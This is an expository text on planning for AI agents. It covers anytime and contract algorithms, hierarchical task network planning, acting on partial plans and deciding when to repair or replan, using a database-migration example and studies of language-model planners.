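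All this assumes that the agent can recognise a good plan. This is hard even for the courier's tour, whose length is easy to measure. A tour of length 250 may be the shortest possible for one set of stops and two and a half times the shortest length for another, so its length alone doesn't show how much it could be improved. Hansen and Zilberstein suggest using a limit on how far the current answer can be from the best one, if the algorithm can calculate one. Otherwise, monitoring depends on how accurately the agent estimates the plan's quality.

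### Algorithms that need a time limit in advance

Some planning methods, called contract algorithms, need to know their running time before they start and may have no plan ready until that time is up. Farquhar gives the example of a route finder that chooses how detailed a map to use. It may choose a coarse map if it has two minutes and a fine one if it has twenty. If it starts on the fine map and the agent interrupts it after two minutes, it may have no route.

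Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones. An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits and keeping the last finished answer. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed doubling the limit each time. The table shows the worst case, in which the agent has to act just before a run finishes.

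| Length of the current run (minutes) | Total time when it finishes | Longest run already finished | Total time divided by longest finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. If the agent is interrupted at any point after its first run finishes, it has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the one it could have made if it had known in advance how much time it had. A computer four times as fast would make up the difference.

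Doubling the length of each run balances the time lost to an unfinished run against the time spent on short runs that the agent will throw away. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), because the agent loses the unfinished run and all but the last of the finished ones. This ratio is smallest, at 4, when r is 2. It rises to 4.5 when r is 3, because the unfinished run can be very long, and also when r is 1.5, because the agent spends more time on short runs. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no other sequence of runs on a single processor does better when nothing is known about the deadline. With more processors, the agent can do several runs at once. Bernstein and colleagues found the best schedule for any number of processors, which reduces the ratio to about 2.6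 with two and brings it close to 1 with very many.

The factor of four applies to time, but the loss of quality depends on the profile. If the database planner were a contract algorithm with the same curve as before, an interruption just before 15 minutes would leave a plan of quality 55 instead of 95. An interruption just before 63 minutes would leave one of quality 96 instead of almost 100. So when returns diminish, not knowing the deadline lowers quality most if the deadline is early.

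### Starting before the plan is finished

An agent can often plan while it acts instead of finishing its plan first. Boddy and Dean's robot courier can work out the path to its fifth stop while walking to its first. Their scheduling procedure works backward from the last path, giving each path as much useful planning time as it can, and places that planning in periods when the robot is already travelling. Even when planning isn't worth standing still for, the robot should plan later paths on its way to earlier stops, because this causes no delay.

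*Reasoning About When to Start Acting* (1994) returned to the robot courier and examined when such an agent should begin acting. It showed the limitations of an idealised rule from earlier work, justified a revised rule, and implemented it in an algorithm called "step choice", which makes the decision while the agent is running. In experiments on a simplified courier task, step choice outperformed agents that always acted, always computed, or relied on strategies built around anytime algorithms. Goodwin (1994), in *Reasoning About What to Plan*, notes that any such rule is an approximation, since only an omniscient agent could tell without computation when planning was worthwhile.

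The basic stopping rule can keep an agent waiting far too long if it ignores planning during execution. Suppose that the database agent loses 4 units of value for each minute of delay, and that only a quarter of each improvement in its plan depends on what it does first. It can make the other three quarters while its first step, copying a large batch, is running. After t minutes, delaying the first step to keep planning gains only 5e^(−t/5) units a minute rather than 20e^(−t/5). This gain falls to 4 after about 1.1 minutes, so the agent should start copying then instead of after eight minutes, provided that copying takes long enough for it to finish planning.

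Starting early makes sense only if the first step will do no harm if the plan later changes. Copying a batch is safe, but if the first step were deleting old records to make room, far more of the plan's value would depend on that step, and starting early would be a mistake.

### Planning against a deadline

A deadline changes the problem because a plan keeps its full value until the deadline and is worthless afterward. If an agent has one anytime algorithm and a clear external deadline, such as the end of the action it is carrying out, Farquhar advises running the algorithm until then. The decision is harder when the agent has several unfinished plans with different deadlines.

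*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that can reach an airport by bus or taxi. The agent should work out the details of the bus plan only if it can finish before the bus leaves. If two plans each need five more minutes of work and both expire in six, the agent should put all its effort into one, because dividing the time equally would leave both unfinished. The aim is to maximise the chance that at least one plan is ready in time.

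They show that the agent may do better by changing its schedule as results come in. In one of their examples, the agent has three possible plans:

- The first has a 50% chance of working and must be ready by time 2. It takes one unit of time to complete in 10% of cases and two units in the rest.
- The second has a 50% chance of working, takes two units and must be ready by time 4.
- The third has a 60% chance of working, takes three units and must also be ready by time 4.

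The best fixed schedule, working on the first plan and then the second, succeeds 75% of the time. But if the first plan fails after one unit of time, there is just enough time left for the third, which is more likely to work than the second. Switching to the third plan when this happens raises the chance of success to 75.5%. The gain is small because the case is rare. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard even if every deadline is known, but with known deadlines and a suitable form of diminishing returns, it can be done in polynomial time. Shperberg and colleagues based a quick approximate method on this easier case, and it worked well in their tests.

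An agent also needs time to carry out its plan. If moving a company's database takes four hours and the database must be working again by 6 a.m., even a perfect plan is too late if it is ready at 3 a.m. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that must choose which option to work out in detail before they know how long planning or execution will take. In its example, a chef has 15 minutes to serve a meal and needs a pot. One pot is nearby but under a stack of dishes, and another is far away but easy to take out. The paper's approximate method, which learns from past planning times, needed very little computing time and performed almost as well as a much slower search through possible futures.

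### Language models as anytime planners

A language model writes a plan from beginning to end. If time runs out halfway through writing a 40-step plan for the database move, the agent has only the first 20 steps. The courier could use half a path because it had a safe, though slow, way to finish the journey. The database agent may be able to improvise the remaining copying in the same way, but the missing steps would include comparing the two databases before the deletion. It would be safer for the model to write a short plan for the whole job first and then improve it, since the agent could stop after any revision and still have a complete plan.

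Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they start on an answer, so an interruption during the reasoning leaves no plan. The software around the model can end the reasoning early and have the model answer from what it has written so far. This makes the procedure interruptible, but the plan may be poor if the model was still pursuing an approach it would have later rejected. A contract algorithm chooses a method that will finish in the time available, so a model with a limit on its reasoning length works as one only if it takes the limit into account. Otherwise, the limit cuts off the reasoning at whatever point it has reached.

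More reasoning doesn't always improve the answer. One interruptible method is to have the model attempt a question several times and take the most common answer, as Yao and colleagues did in some of their ReAct experiments. If a question has two possible answers, the attempts are independent and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right 64.8% of the time and a vote among five 68.3%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35.2% and 31.7% of the time, so more attempts make the result worse. Average accuracy across easy and hard questions could still rise with more attempts, even though accuracy on the hard ones falls. ReAct's repetitive loops also add delay without improving the answer.

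*Computational Limits* suggests storing the best solution found so far and returning that, so that quality doesn't fall. The courier can do this because it can compare the lengths of two tours. A language model comparing two migration plans may overlook the same problem it overlooked when writing them. A trial on a copy of a few hundred records would give the agent something to measure, such as the number of orders that no longer match a customer, but the trial would miss any problem that doesn't occur in the sample.

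A company that moves many databases could build a performance profile from past jobs. For each job, it would stop the agent's planning after one, two, four and eight minutes, have it complete a plan each time, run every plan on a copy of the database and count the errors. Keeping the results of individual runs, as well as the average, would show whether plans improve gradually or in jumps, and so whether the agent should use a fixed planning time or check its progress. The company would need to repeat the measurements when it changed the model or took on a different kind of database, because the old profile might no longer apply.

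## How much detail does a plan need before the first action?

A plan for moving a database can cover the whole job in four lines: copy the records, verify the copy, switch the company's programs over to it, and delete the original. But no single command will "verify the copy", so the agent has to turn each line into commands. It can do this for all four lines before it starts, or only for the first.

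People usually put off planning the details. As Consul and colleagues point out, nobody works out how to walk to Terminal C of San Juan Airport before they have a broader plan that takes them there. Waiting saves effort, because the details of a late step often depend on how the early ones turn out. But an agent that waits can carry out an early step in a reasonable way and still make a later one impossible.

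### Splitting a task into smaller ones

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning breaks large tasks into smaller ones until the agent can carry out each one directly. Researchers had been building such planners since the 1970s with little theory behind them. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) set out precise definitions.

A primitive task is an action the agent can carry out directly. Like an action in STRIPS, it has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects. A compound task, such as copying a batch of records, takes several actions. A method describes one way to carry out a compound task, as a set of smaller tasks with constraints on them. The same task may have several methods. For example, the agent could copy a batch with the old system's export tool or through a direct connection.

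The planner then works as follows:

1. It starts with the tasks the user wants done.
2. It picks a task that the agent can't carry out directly and chooses a method for it.
3. It replaces the task with the method's smaller tasks and adds the method's constraints to the existing ones. This is called decomposition.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only primitive tasks remain, then looks for an order that satisfies every constraint. If there is none, it goes back and tries another method.

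After the planner has expanded one batch, the plan for the database looks like this:

- Copy the records
  - Copy batch 1
    - Export customers 1 to 10,000 to a file
    - Convert the dates in the file
    - Convert the telephone numbers in the file
    - Load the file into the new database
  - Copy batches 2 to 8
- Verify the copy
- Switch the programs over
- Delete the original

Eight batches of four commands make 32 steps. If the agent needs four more to verify the copy, three to switch the programs over and one to delete the original, the full plan has 40 steps. So far the planner has written out only four.

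Ordering constraints put verification after the last batch and deletion after the switch-over, but leave the agent free to copy the batches in any order. A constraint can also require a fact to stay true throughout an interval. Here the original must not change between the start of copying and the end of verification, or the comparison will show differences that aren't copying errors.

A STRIPS planner accepts any sequence of actions that makes the goal true. If the goal is for two databases to match, emptying both would count as a solution. An HTN planner accepts only plans it can build from the methods it has, so the person who writes the methods can rule out unwanted shortcuts. In an example from Erol and colleagues, a planner has to get someone without a driving licence to New York. Learning to drive and passing the test would solve the problem, but the user can rule this out by allowing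 the driving method only for people who already have a licence.

### What HTN planning can express, and how hard it is

Erol and colleagues proved that HTNs can represent problems that STRIPS can't. Many researchers in the early 1990s had regarded HTNs as a way to make planning faster and assumed that STRIPS could represent the same problems. Suppose an agent must lock any number of tables and later unlock them in reverse order. A single HTN method can describe this as locking a table, doing an inner task, and unlocking the table, where the inner task may be the same task again. A STRIPS problem has a fixed, finite set of facts, so it can't represent an unlimited number of locks. Every STRIPS problem does have an HTN version with the same solutions.

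This extra power makes planning harder. In STRIPS, a plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, so a planner has a finite number of plans to consider. A compound task may require passing through a state many times, as a series of round trips does, and then there is no limit on how long the plan may have to be. Erol and colleagues proved that no program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists, even if each method contains at most two tasks in a fixed order. Their proof turns two grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols, into two compound tasks. The actions of these tasks must alternate and match, so a plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string. Mathematicians already knew that no program can always determine whether two grammars have a string in common.

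If every method splits a task into tasks of a strictly lower level, the planner can expand a task only a limited number of times, so a program can always find out whether a plan exists. The database example meets this condition because copying a batch never involves moving a whole database. Putting all tasks in a fixed order also guarantees an answer, although the time needed may still grow exponentially with the size of the problem, or faster. Erol and colleagues conclude that the hardest part of HTN planning is handling interactions between compound tasks, especially when the planner can mix the steps of one with the steps of another. In *UMCP*, they gave an HTN planning procedure and proved it sound, meaning that every plan it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan if there is one.

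### Acting on the first branch

Interactions between tasks also determine whether an agent can safely act on an unfinished plan. In *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez state that the steps of an outline must be serializable, which means that however the agent carries out the first step, it can still find a way to carry out the later ones. If this is true at every step, the agent can carry out the first step and look at the result before working out the second.

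The four-line database plan looks serializable but isn't. In the old database, every customer has a number. The new database assigns its own numbers, so the agent leaves the old ones out of the export. All 32 copying commands run without an error. When the agent starts on the second line, it realizes that verifying the copy means matching each new record with its original. Without the old numbers, it can match only by name and email address, and some customers share an email address. Copying everything again takes 16 minutes at 30 seconds a step, whereas including the old numbers from the start would have added one column to the export.

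The loss would be permanent if the agent had deleted each batch from the old database after copying it, perhaps to save space. The four-line outline rules this out by putting the deletion last.

The agent could have avoided the mistake by working out only what verification requires from the copy, without planning verification in full. It could have done this by working backward through the outline, asking what must be true before each step can start, and adding the answer to what the earlier steps must achieve. "Copy the records" would then become "copy the records with their old numbers". The agent could work out the commands for the comparison later.

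### When every outline has a workable version

Hierarchical planners have a related problem even if they never act. A planner may spend time filling in an outline, find that no version of it works, and have to write another. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes hierarchies in which this never happens. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can turn every correct outline into a full plan without changing the outline.

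Planning in outline can greatly reduce search if the property holds. Suppose a plan takes 16 actions and the planner has three options for each. There are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible sequences. If the planner instead starts with a single line and expands it four times, each time replacing every line with two more detailed ones, it makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 replacements. It considers 3² = 9 pairs for each replacement, or 135 in all, assuming that the replacements don't affect one another.

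Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, note that few practical hierarchies have the property, so they analysed what happens when each outline has only some probability p of being refinable to the next level. If the four expansions are independent, the planner gets from the single line to the full plan without backtracking about 66% of the time when p is 0.9, and about 6% of the time when p is 0.5. In their experiments, outlines made planning faster only when the planner could refine most of them, and sometimes made it slower when it couldn't. Their program, Highpoint, tests and improves hierarchies, and its hierarchies worked better than those of the earlier program it was based on.

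The downward refinement property isn't enough for an agent that acts before it has finished planning. It requires only that some way of copying the records allows verification to succeed. The failed database move is consistent with the property because the agent could have copied the old numbers. To act on the first line alone, the agent needs verification to remain possible whichever way of copying it might choose.

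### Describing the outcome of an outline step

An outline is easier to check if each line has a stated outcome. This is difficult for a compound task because its result depends on how the agent carries it out. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, describe the outcome as the set of states the agent could reach, depending on the method it chooses. They call the approach angelic because the agent itself will later choose among these outcomes, in its own interest.

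The exact set may be hard to work out, so the planner uses two approximations. The smaller set contains only states the agent can definitely reach, and the larger set contains every state it might reach. If the smaller set for the whole outline includes a state that meets the goal, some way of filling in the outline will work, and the planner can commit to it before choosing any commands. If even the larger set includes no such state, the planner can discard the outline. Otherwise it has to add more detail to find out. After committing, the planner works backward from the goal, and for each line it picks an end state from which the next line can succeed. For "copy the records", this would be a state in which the new database includes the old numbers.

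The guarantee is only as reliable as the stated outcomes, and it covers only uncertainty that the agent can settle by its own choices. The agent can choose whether to export the old numbers, but it can't choose whether the network drops some records during loading. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez mention an alternative by Robert Goldman that treats open choices as the agent's own during planning and as an opponent's during execution, which is a safer assumption about a network. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) offers a guarantee for agents with both a high-level and a low-level description. If the high-level description is a sound abstraction of the low-level one, as the paper mathematically defines it, the agent can plan with the high-level description, then refine and execute the plan with the low-level one.

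### Filling in the detail on the way

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez built a planner that lets a simulated robot carry out the first step of an outline before planning the later steps in detail. They argue that detailed plans for the distant future are usually wasted, because nobody can predict exactly what will happen.

In their main example, the robot has to wash an object, A, and put it in a storage room. Its outline has two steps, washing A and then placing it in storage. To get A into the washer, the robot first has to move B and C, which are in the way. It plans how to get A into storage only after washing it, starting from where A ended up in the washer, so it didn't have to predict that position. On the way to storage it finds another object, D, blocking its path, so it puts A down, moves D and picks A up again.

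The planner ignores some preconditions when it first writes the outline, then adds them as it fills in the detail. It also works backward from the goal, so each line comes with the conditions that the rest of the outline needs. For instance, the plan for the storage step includes the condition that A must stay clean, a precaution that would have saved the customer numbers.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez report one typical run for each of five tasks:

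| Task | Plans made | Steps in the longest plan | Steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two blocks | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Wash one object | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| Wash all objects | 26 | 6 | 22 |
| Clean a house | 89 | 4 | 36 |
| Clean and tidy a house | 169 | 7 | 65 |

The robot carried out 65 steps to clean and tidy the house but never needed a plan longer than seven. Search time generally grows exponentially with the length of a plan, so many short plans take far less computing than one long one. *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, reports tests of a later version of the method in a simulated kitchen, where it solved problems that took about 100 operations, each picking up or putting down an object.

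Swapping two blocks shows what happens when the steps aren't serializable. Each block occupies the place where the other has to go, so achieving one half of the goal can interfere with the other. When the planner finds such a conflict, it plans the two steps together. The robot finished the task, but the planner made 22 plans for only eight steps, and Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez say the hierarchy didn't really help.

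There is a proof that the robot will eventually reach its goal if three conditions hold. The goal must be reachable at the start, the descriptions of the robot's actions must be complete and correct, and the robot must be able to reverse the effects of anything it does. Under these conditions, a robot that acts on a bad outline loses only the time it takes to undo the damage. The proof assumes that the planner considers every option. The actual program considers only a few of the possible paths and positions, so it can miss a solution.

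The third condition is reasonable for a robot moving boxes, but it fails when the database agent deletes the original data. The agent therefore needs to work out every later step that might depend on that data before deleting it. If it deleted the data before switching the programs over, it would first have to check in detail what each program reads. Putting the deletion last lets the agent leave the other steps in outline for longer. This order also matters to a person who approves the plan as an outline, because "copy the records" could describe a copy with or without customer numbers.

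### Language models that split tasks

HTN planning has always depended on people to write the methods, which takes a lot of work. Language models can suggest ways to split up almost any task, but their suggestions may be wrong. ADaPT, a 2023 method by Archiki Prasad and colleagues, had a model attempt a task as a whole and split it into parts only if the attempt failed. The model then treated each part the same way, so it added detail only where it had trouble. This is efficient in a text game, where a failed attempt does little harm, but an agent should work out whether its plan is detailed enough before it tries to delete a database.

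More recent systems combine a language model with a conventional planner. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) starts with an HTN planner that uses methods written by people. If no method works for a task, the planner prompts ChatGPT for a way to do it, supplying the current state, the available actions, and the task's preconditions and effects. A second prompt has ChatGPT rewrite its answer using only the available actions.

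The planner then adds a verifier task after the suggested actions. This task does nothing, but its preconditions are the effects the original task was supposed to have. If ChatGPT's actions would not produce those effects, the preconditions fail and the planner rejects the suggestion. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound, so any plan it returns is correct. It isn't complete, so it may fail to find a plan that exists.

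The researchers tested ChatHTN on parcel transport, household chores, and search and rescue by drone. For each, they took one typical problem and removed either a single method or all the methods for one task. ChatHTN always found a plan within the five attempts allowed, usually on the first. Three cases took two attempts. The top-level parcel task took four attempts without any of its methods and five without one important method. When the researchers made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed a sequence of actions, but the verifier tasks caught the error.

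Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that they also needed verifier tasks after methods written by people. These methods had always produced correct plans when used together, but sometimes failed once ChatGPT had supplied part of the plan. A suggestion can be right for its own task and still leave things in a state that the later methods weren't designed for, as the database agent did when it left out the customer numbers.

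A verifier task checks only the listed effects. If the listed effect of copying is that every customer has a record in the new database, the copy without customer numbers passes. The proof also assumes that the planner has correct descriptions of what each action does, which are much harder to provide for a company's software than for simulated parcels.

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN to turn each successful ChatGPT answer into a reusable method. If ChatGPT provides the steps for a drone to rescue Maria, the planner replaces the names with variables and can then plan John's rescue without querying ChatGPT again. To determine when the new method applies, the planner works backward from the desired effects through the actions and collects the conditions each action needs.

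They removed one method at a time and had the planner attempt ten random problems, some of which needed more than 70 actions. With learning, the planner asked ChatGPT fewer questions and solved at least as many problems as before, sometimes more. It can solve more because asking fewer questions leaves fewer chances for a wrong answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time, five separate answers are all right only 59% of the time, whereas a planner that learns from the first correct answer doesn't have to ask again. However, the learned methods are fixed lists of actions, so a method learned from rescuing two survivors at one location doesn't work for three.

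Xu and Muñoz-Avila also found that the planner did poorly when it lacked the method for the top-level task, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan as one long list of actions. Their tests and the original ChatHTN tests used GPT-4-turbo. Current models are much more capable, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail today. *HELP* (2025) uses language-model agents to split household instructions into smaller goals for a robot, and every model there also did worse on longer tasks.

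Other systems give the language model a smaller role. *SCOPE* (2025) uses a language model only once, to teach a hierarchical planner for text-based environments. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues had nine models write programs that estimate how many actions a partly expanded plan still needs. An ordinary HTN planner used these estimates to decide which possibilities to explore first. A bad estimate can slow the planner but can't make it return an incorrect plan.

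The planner solved 143 of 180 standard problems when it used one language model and one search algorithm chosen in advance for each type of problem. It solved 132 and 130 with two conventional ways of estimating the remaining work. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because the 143 includes any problem that at least one of the chosen model's programs solved. PANDA, a leading conventional planner, solved 153 with its best settings. The models' programs helped most when the work a task required depended on the current state, for example when a crate might have others stacked on top of it. They made little difference when the methods already determined how much work was left. Many of the 928 programs the models wrote didn't run, and only 482 solved even one problem.

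## When should an agent keep its plan and when should it revise it?

The database agent's plan requires the old records to stay unchanged from when copying starts until verification ends, but the agent can't always stop people from changing them. Suppose it has copied four of the eight batches when the company starts a loyalty scheme and an employee adds a column of points to the old database. The plan leaves this column out of the export. Verification compares only the exported columns, so it passes, and the last step deletes the only record of the points.

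The agent could repair the plan by adding the column to the four remaining exports and inserting one step to fetch the points for customers it has already copied. This might delay the job by two and a half minutes: one minute to work out the repair, 30 seconds to run the extra step and one minute for a person to approve the change. Planning the whole move again might delay it by 17 and a half minutes: 8 minutes to plan, one minute for a person to approve the new plan, 30 seconds to empty the new database and 8 minutes to redo the 16 copying steps.

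Revising a plan therefore takes computation, and it may also waste finished work, require the agent to undo some of its actions and make an earlier approval out of date. Wasted work matters only if the new plan has to do it again. The time the agent has already spent copying is gone whichever plan it follows, so it isn't a reason to keep the old one. If V is the value of the rest of the job under each plan, and S is the total cost of switching, the agent should revise when

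V(new) − V(old) > S.

The agent doesn't know V(new) until it has looked for a new plan, and by then it has already done some of the computing. So it first has to decide whether to reconsider at all. It may delete the loyalty points if it reconsiders too rarely, but reconsidering too often wastes time confirming that its plan is fine.

### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulated world for studying when an agent should keep or revise its plan. A robot on a grid scores points by bringing tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets, so a hole may vanish while the robot is heading for it, or a better one may open nearby. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to control an agent's reasoning to depend largely on its environment.

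In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that committing to a plan could be effective, even though a committed agent sometimes misses a better option.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports a larger test in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and could build stockpiles of tiles. The test covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the robot takes to move one square. The measure was effectiveness, the robot's normalised score.

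More committed agents generally scored higher. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew as the world sped up, then shrank, but never became negative. It was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. Pollack's explanation is that a faster world offers more new options and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them saves more. But missed opportunities also do more damage as the world speeds up, and in the fastest world both agents scored badly.

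In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge found conditions in which the cautious agent did better. Their agent only had to reach holes on a grid 20 squares wide. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved, and varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80, with 25 runs of 15,000 time steps per condition. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most because it made a new plan before every action.

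Pollack's agents, by contrast, lost time whenever they deliberated, and even the most committed of them could occasionally interrupt a plan for a sufficiently important option. These differences probably explain why commitment never hurt in Pollack's test. Commitment doesn't help an agent that plans instantly, and it is riskier in a fast-changing world if the agent can't be interrupted at all.

A company's database changes slowly compared with a Tileworld, and replanning a migration takes minutes, so these results favour a fairly committed agent. However, a Tileworld agent that sticks to a bad plan only loses some points and can go on to the next hole. The database agent may not be able to undo a deletion, so it still needs to reconsider its plan before that step.

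### Making reconsideration a decision

Kinny and Georgeff's agents had a level of commitment that the designer fixed in advance. Schut and Wooldridge instead had the agent decide at each step whether to reconsider its plan, using Russell and Wefald's theory of the value of computation. The agent carries out the next action in the plan unless it expects deliberating to be worth more.

In Tileworld, the agent can't know whether a better hole has appeared without deliberating, but Schut and Wooldridge supplied it with statistics on how often holes appear. It keeps going if

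distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes,

where the new holes are those that have probably appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10 squares. If the agent expects two new holes, it keeps going only if its chosen hole is less than 5 squares away. If it expects half a hole, it keeps going if the distance is less than 20. The agent therefore becomes less committed the longer it has gone without reconsidering, and more committed as it nears its goal.

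When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than the bold and cautious agents at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness fell close to the bold agent's, although it needed far fewer moves to achieve it.

The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. This is surprising because slow planning seems like a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world can change more during a long planning period, so replanning sooner becomes attractive. Their general model subtracts the time spent deliberating, but the Tileworld rule leaves it out. A rule that included it might have made the agent more committed.

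The rule also depends on statistics that somebody has to provide, and Schut and Wooldridge assumed they never changed. Nobody knows, for example, how often employees add columns to a particular database. Schut and Wooldridge mention another approach, by Manuela Veloso and colleagues, in which an agent monitors the facts its plan depends on and treats a change in any of them as a reason to replan. The database agent could quickly check the list of columns before each batch and discover the loyalty points. An agent that replans at fixed intervals might not notice them until several batches later. But someone has to work out which facts to monitor, and these differ between kinds of task.

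### Repairing the plan or starting again

When an agent revises its plan, repairing the old one is no easier in the worst case than writing a new one, as Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*. They studied STRIPS problems in which an agent has a plan for one problem and must solve another while keeping at least k steps of that plan. If k is zero, this is the same as planning from scratch, so a method that could always repair plans quickly could also always create them quickly.

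Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than starting again. Nebel and Koehler proved that some problems can be solved in polynomial time, but finding a solution that keeps a given number of old steps is NP-hard, even if the starting state is the same and the goal differs by a single fact. Keeping old steps adds a constraint, and a planner generally has no quick way to find the largest reusable part of a plan before it starts filling the gaps. Nebel and Koehler therefore recommend keeping as many steps as possible only when retaining them is important, such as when a plan fails during execution and other commitments depend on it.

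In practice, repairing a plan to fit new circumstances is often faster than planning from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two approaches in *Plan stability*. Their repair method kept the new plan closer to the old one and could find it more efficiently. They called this closeness "stability", a term they took by analogy from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).

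Fox and colleagues measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. Repairing the database plan replaces four export commands and adds one command, so the distance from the rest of the old plan is 4 + 5 = 9. Starting again gives a distance of 25, because the agent also has to empty the new database and repeat the first four batches.

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, found a way to make an ordinary planner look for the workable plan closest to the old one. Each new action added or old action dropped adds 1 to a plan's score, while reused actions add nothing. The plan with the lowest possible score is therefore the one with the fewest actions added or dropped.

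Saetti and Scala tested this on problems from a 2018 planning competition, disrupting each one by carrying out one, two or five random actions before the plan began. With a simple search method, the planner solved 189 of 318 problems by repair, which looks for the plan closest to the original, and 118 by planning from scratch. Repair's advantage shrank as the disruption grew. After one random action, the planner solved 74 of 106 problems by repair and 39 from scratch, but after five it solved 49 by repair and 37 from scratch. With Delfi1, the winner of the competition, planning from scratch solved slightly more problems overall than repair, 243 against 229. Saetti and Scala suspect that this was because Delfi1 took a long time to prepare the much larger problem descriptions their repair method produces.

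Saetti and Scala point out that stability matters most when people have already put considerable effort into checking a plan. A person who approved the 40-step migration could approve the repair by reading only the nine differences. But this measure of distance ignores the order of actions. If a revision moved the deletion ahead of verification, the distance from the approved plan would be zero, even though a mistake in the copy could now be permanent. A small change may therefore need fresh approval more than a large one does.

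### Language models that rewrite their own programs

Language-model agents often write their plans as short programs that call tools. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a program an agent should be able to change while the program is running. They paused the program between tool calls and had the same language model review it. In one condition, the program always continued unchanged. In another, the reviewer could change the data in the next call, such as the name of a file. In the third, the reviewer could also replace all the remaining code. In every condition, the agent could still plan normally once a program had finished.

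The table shows how many tasks the agent completed. Results for the file tasks are ranges because Ning and colleagues ran several series with different starting programs and reviewers. ALFWorld is the text-based game of household chores, and AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated apps.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Keep the program | Change the next call | Replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
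| Files, reviewer reasons at length | 20 | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| Files, fast reviewer | 20 | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| ALFWorld, 52 scenes | 87 | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| ALFWorld, 4 scenes | 134 | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| AppWorld, normal | 168 | 144 | 141 | 145 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 417 | 270 | 272 | 271 |

Being able to replace the program helped on the file tasks when the reviewer reasoned at length, but it made little difference in AppWorld and did some harm in the second set of ALFWorld tasks. When it helped, it often fixed a specific fault. In one task, the agent had to select students from a large set of records. The original program read the files one at a time and reached its limit of 100 calls without finishing. With replacement allowed, the first 88 calls were the same, but the new program then read many files at once and finished after 94 calls in total.

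Review can also require a lot of computing. On the 87 ALFWorld tasks, one agent had a reviewer that reasoned at length and could replace the program. This agent completed two more tasks than the agent that kept its program, but generated about 30 times as much text.

Ning and colleagues also found that an agent can replace a good program before it has time to work. In one task, the agent had to move files into folders by date. Its program failed because a folder was missing, so it did need a revision, but the agent then kept rewriting its replacements. For two failed runs, Ning and colleagues tested what would have happened if the agent had kept each replacement. In the first run, 49 of 71 replacements would have met the goal, and in the second, 46 of 62.

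Repeated review can lead an agent to use up all its calls without completing a program, even if most of the replacements it tries would work. Suppose a program needs ten calls to finish, and a reviewer has a 20% chance of replacing it after each of the first nine. The program's chance of finishing is then 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

The two runs show that constant revision can make an agent fail after it has already found a solution. They don't show how often this happens, because both come from the same task and replacements within a run resemble one another. Ning and colleagues also tested a general rule of keeping the first revision on 23 other runs in which the agent had replaced its program. The rule did slightly worse than repeated review, with 11 runs succeeding instead of 14. It improved no run, and in the three it made worse, later reviews had completed a repair that the first revision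 left unfinished.

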